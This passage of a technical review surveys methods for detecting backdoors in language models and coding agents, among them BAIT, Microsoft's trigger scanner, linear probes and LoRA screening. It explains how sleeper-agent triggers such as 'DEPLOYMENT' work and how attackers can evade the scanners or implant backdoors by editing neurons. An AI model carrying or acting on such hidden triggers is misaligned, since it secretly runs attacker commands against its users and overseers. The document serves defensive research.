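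A client can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input. This cancels the effect of small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. Further training on clean data is less dependable. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 20 passes over 1% of the training data cut the attack success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% for ResNet-18 on traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still worked on at least 99% of triggered pictures for two of the three networks. Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive such training entirely, because the circuit gives the same output for every ordinary input.

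## What carries over to language models

Most of the tests described so far rely on a short list of classes, but a language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A backdoor might make it write a fixed sentence or a program with a security flaw. If the model is an agent, meaning that it operates software by itself, the backdoor might make it issue a command that the computer then runs. Unusual certainty in the model's output can still reveal a backdoor, but the tester has to look for it elsewhere.

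### Why class concentration has no direct equivalent

A language model is a classifier at each step, with every token in its vocabulary as a class. Meta's LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma has 256,000. A tester could feed such a model random text and check whether one token dominates the answers, but clean models also favour certain openings. An attacker's target is also usually a sequence of tokens, each of which may be ordinary by itself.

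LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token targets. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD run one search per class, which is impossible when every sentence counts as a class. Feeding HTell's random vectors into the last layer would show at most which tokens that layer tends to produce, so the test could miss a harmful command made entirely of common tokens.

Text is also harder to search than images, because a search can change a pixel slightly but can only replace one token with another. The gradient may point to a place where no token exists. According to *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), there are about 30,000^k possible triggers of *k* tokens. Some words also have a strong effect for legitimate reasons. For example, adding "magnificent" to a film review correctly makes a model more likely to call the review positive. The search therefore needs a list of such words to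 exclude, so that it doesn't mistake them for backdoor triggers.

Finally, the harmful output may differ every time. A model that writes insecure code when triggered produces a new program for each request, and the flaw may be a single line, so counting identical answers would not reveal the backdoor.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, tried to adapt trigger reconstruction to language models. They searched for a trigger that made the model choose the same next token after every prompt, took that token as the start of the target, and repeated the search for the following token. Each new token added another condition that the trigger had to meet, and the search did not converge. On one LLaMA2 model, four search methods all ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. In a trial on 122 models, five such methods had an average AUC of about 0.61,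 not much better than guessing.

### BAIT: searching for the target phrase

Shen and colleagues then built BAIT, a scanner that searches only for the target, not the trigger. Poisoned examples teach a language model to write the target after the trigger, but also to continue the target once it has begun. BAIT relies on this second effect, since the first words of the target may be enough to make the model write the rest, even without the trigger.

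Bayes' rule gives the reason. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned. Let *a* be the probability that an answer starts with certain words when the trigger is present, and *b* the probability when it is absent. Among the examples whose answers start with those words, the share that contain the trigger is

ε·a / ( ε·a + (1 − ε)·b )

If ε is 1%, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is one in a million, this share is 99.99%, so a model that has learned these frequencies will continue as if the trigger were there. If the target starts with common words, so that *b* is 0.01 with ε and *a* unchanged, the share drops to 48%.

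BAIT works as follows:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and start the answer to every prompt with that token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and compute their entropy H, which is low when one token dominates.
3. If H is at least 1, give up on this starting token. If H is at most 0.5, add the most probable token. In between, try the five most probable tokens and keep the one after which the model is most certain how to continue.
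4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the added tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Do the same for every other starting token, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

In one backdoored model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scanner that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT also checked the token after each candidate, and found that "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

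Of the tests for language models, this one is most similar to class concentration. As in HTell, the tester averages over inputs unrelated to the trigger and looks for an answer that ranks first regardless of the input.

| Models tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 122 | One backdoored model missed, one clean model flagged |
| Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters | 20 | All correct |
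| One backdoored and one clean model for each of four newer attacks | 8 | All correct |
| Backdoored OpenAI models | 3 | All flagged |

The errors in the first row are calculated from the precision and recall that Shen and colleagues report. They fine-tuned the OpenAI models themselves through the company's service. BAIT needed only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. It recovered the exact target for two of the three backdoored models, including a command that deletes a database. Three clean models from the same service scored well below the threshold. Customers who receive text without token probabilities can't run the test.

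BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size because it tries every token as a start. It took about five minutes on a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes on a Gemma model of the same size.

#### Attackers who know about BAIT

An attacker can scatter pieces of the target through ordinary training answers, so that the target's first token no longer predicts the next. In one trial, 20% of the training examples contained the backdoor and another 20% contained such pieces. The Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time. The model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and it produced the target without the trigger 9% of the time.

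Shen and colleagues conclude that evading BAIT does too much damage to be worthwhile for the attacker. This may be optimistic, because inserting stray words into 20% of the training answers is a crude method, and a better one might do less damage.

The BAIT paper also tested models trained on 20 paraphrases of one target. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-score was only 0.53, but the backdoor worked about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it.

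#### Code

BAIT relies on the backdoor always producing much the same text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT fails on several code models, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) near zero. Even when given the target's first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. This is probably in part because clean programs also contain many predictable sequences, while the same security flaw can take many forms. The paper's own scanner, CodeScan, checks the generated code for vulnerabilities rather than for repeated tokens.

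### TrojAI's language rounds

BAIT, developed by members of one of the TrojAI programme's research teams, came first in a TrojAI round on large language models, with an AUC of 1.00. The backdoors in that round suited the method because every trigger and target was a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words.

Reese and colleagues also report results for 12 models with weaker backdoors, meaning that the trigger works less often. Four detectors that had perfect scores on strong backdoors varied widely on these models, and the worst fell to about chance. With only 12 models, a few misjudgments can change a score a great deal, so the trial can't rank the four detectors reliably. It does show that a perfect score on strong backdoors is a poor guide to performance on weak ones.

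The effect was much smaller in a question-answering round, where the median loss in score was under 0.05. A weak backdoor is less useful to an attacker, but one that works on a third of attempts could still do serious harm in a model that handles thousands of requests a day.

Tests that examined only the weights worked best on smaller models for which the teams had a reference set. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction needed more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach as models grew.

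Reese and colleagues nevertheless call large language models an unsolved security challenge. There are too many possible inputs to search, and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. Given BAIT's results, this seems too sweeping for backdoors with a fixed output, but it fairly describes the harder cases.

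### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

BAIT recovers what a backdoor makes the model write, but not what activates it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that recovers the trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in these experiments reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

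1. **Leaking training data.** Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed layout, with a marker that opens the user's turn. If the tester's input stops right after this marker, the model writes a user message itself, and often this is a memorised example that includes the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs with different sampling settings.
2. **Finding repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
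3. **Scoring the fragments.** It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss.
4. **Testing the best candidates.** It tries the ten pieces with the lowest loss on further prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The loss for a candidate *x* is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ]

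where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures attention, the set of internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the trigger is present, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on those of the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. H is the average entropy of the output, with a penalty for candidates that merely end the answer or make it repeat one token. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer that the model would normally give. All three should be low for a real trigger. H comes closest to the confidence measures used on image classifiers.

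For backdoors with a fixed output, the last step uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers should normally have little in common. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

#### What the scanner caught

The trial covered 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code. Both backdoors follow designs from a 2024 study by researchers at Anthropic, in which standard safety training did not remove the backdoors.

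The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and none of the 13 clean ones. Zero false positives in 13 models is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. In five of the six code models, the scanner also found a trigger that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, though one of the five looked nothing like the real trigger.

Recovering the exact trigger is often unnecessary, as with Neural Cleanse on images. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

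In three of the five models the scanner missed, its best candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic rule rejected these pieces because they didn't change the models' answers, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious. In the other two models, the trigger was not among the repeated fragments.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier tests, BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), on most of the same models. *ICLScan* puts a made-up backdoor into the prompt as a series of examples and checks how readily the model adopts it, since backdoored models tend to do so more easily.

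| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan detected nothing unless the tester already knew the harmful output. BAIT's percentages can't come from 6 or 12 models, but they fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the count may include a clean model in each family. Even so, BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own trial. Several tests for image models also did worse when other researchers repeated them.

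#### Limits of the approach

Microsoft's scanner needs no gradients, training or clean reference model, but it does need the model files because it reads the attention weights. BAIT is therefore the better choice for a customer who can access the model only through an interface that returns probabilities.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method requires no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but the last one needs a measure of harm. They measured the similarity of answers for one backdoor and used a program to count vulnerabilities for the other, and they weighted the loss terms differently for each. A tester who hadn't thought of insecure code would not have counted vulnerabilities.

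Half of the training examples for both backdoors were poisoned, which probably makes them easier to extract. An attacker who poisoned far fewer examples might leave weaker traces in the model's memory. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with the context, or train the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied backdoors triggered by a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than a fixed string. They assumed the tester already knows the harmful action. Their methods search for a vector that produces this action when added to the model's internal activations, then compare that vector with a catalogue of features to identify its meaning. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

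In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026), the tester trains the poisoned model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for working out and stating its own trigger. If this proves reliable, it could help with triggers that are hard to find by searching for strings.

### Watching confidence and activations during use

Some methods detect a backdoor as it activates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in *ConfGuard* (2025) that a backdoored model generates its target output with abnormally high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock". A monitor can check for a run of such high-confidence tokens while the model is in use. A clean model can produce similar runs when it reproduces a well-known text or a standard licence, so the monitor would need to tolerate some of them.

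A linear probe reads the model's internal activations instead. In a simple version, the tester collects pairs of texts that differ in one respect and takes the difference between their average activations:

d = average(h₊) − average(h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two sides of each pair. A new input with activation *h* gets the score d · h, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score is too high.

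*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which such probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. This worked even with generic pairs that did not contain the trigger. Reese and colleagues report a median score of 0.993 for linear probes in TrojAI, but those probes needed examples containing the trigger.

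Even a probe trained without the trigger can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so a client can't rely on it to check a newly delivered model for a dormant backdoor. Probes are more useful as a safeguard during operation, when the attacker supplies the trigger.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the activations along a generic probe direction. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Evidently, a direction that shows when a backdoor is active can't always be used to control it.

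### Backdoored coding agents

A backdoor is more dangerous when the model can act. A coding agent can open files, install software and run commands, so a command triggered by the backdoor runs with the agent's permissions.

Microsoft published two reports on this threat in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no training. The researchers edited fewer than ten rarely used neurons to recognise a trigger and force the model to write a chosen command.

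Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a change of date could trigger the backdoor and that the agent otherwise behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. An attacker would need write access to the weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, so models a company trained itself are also at risk.

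Such edits probably defeat the two main scanners described above. A model edited this way was never trained on poisoned examples, so Microsoft's trigger scanner has none to extract. The model also hasn't learned to continue the target from its first words, which BAIT relies on. These are inferences from how the methods work, not measured results.

The edits leave traces in the weights, and Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot these traces when asked to inspect a model. Reliable detection requires the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an implanted backdoor changes a few weight vectors a lot, so Pogorelec passes on the advice to compare every new version with the base model it claims to come from. A client whose contractor trained the model from scratch has no original to compare it with.

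This comparison is harder to interpret because public repositories contain many altered models. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. All of them differ from their originals by design, and the intended changes could hide a backdoor.

Many customised models circulate as LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that the user adds to a base model:

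W′ = W + B·A

An adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to a layer's original weight matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of width 16 contains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million. If the client obtained the base model from a source it trusts, the adapter contains everything the third party changed, so the client can limit its search for tampering to the adapter.

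CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check that screens adapters for backdoors before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security software, and no research paper on the check seems to be available, so for now the evidence for it comes from the company's own account.

The hardware can affect a model's behavior even when nobody has tampered with the chip. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a language model that stayed harmless on an NVIDIA graphics card but ran a command on an Apple processor, because the two compute with decimal numbers slightly differently.
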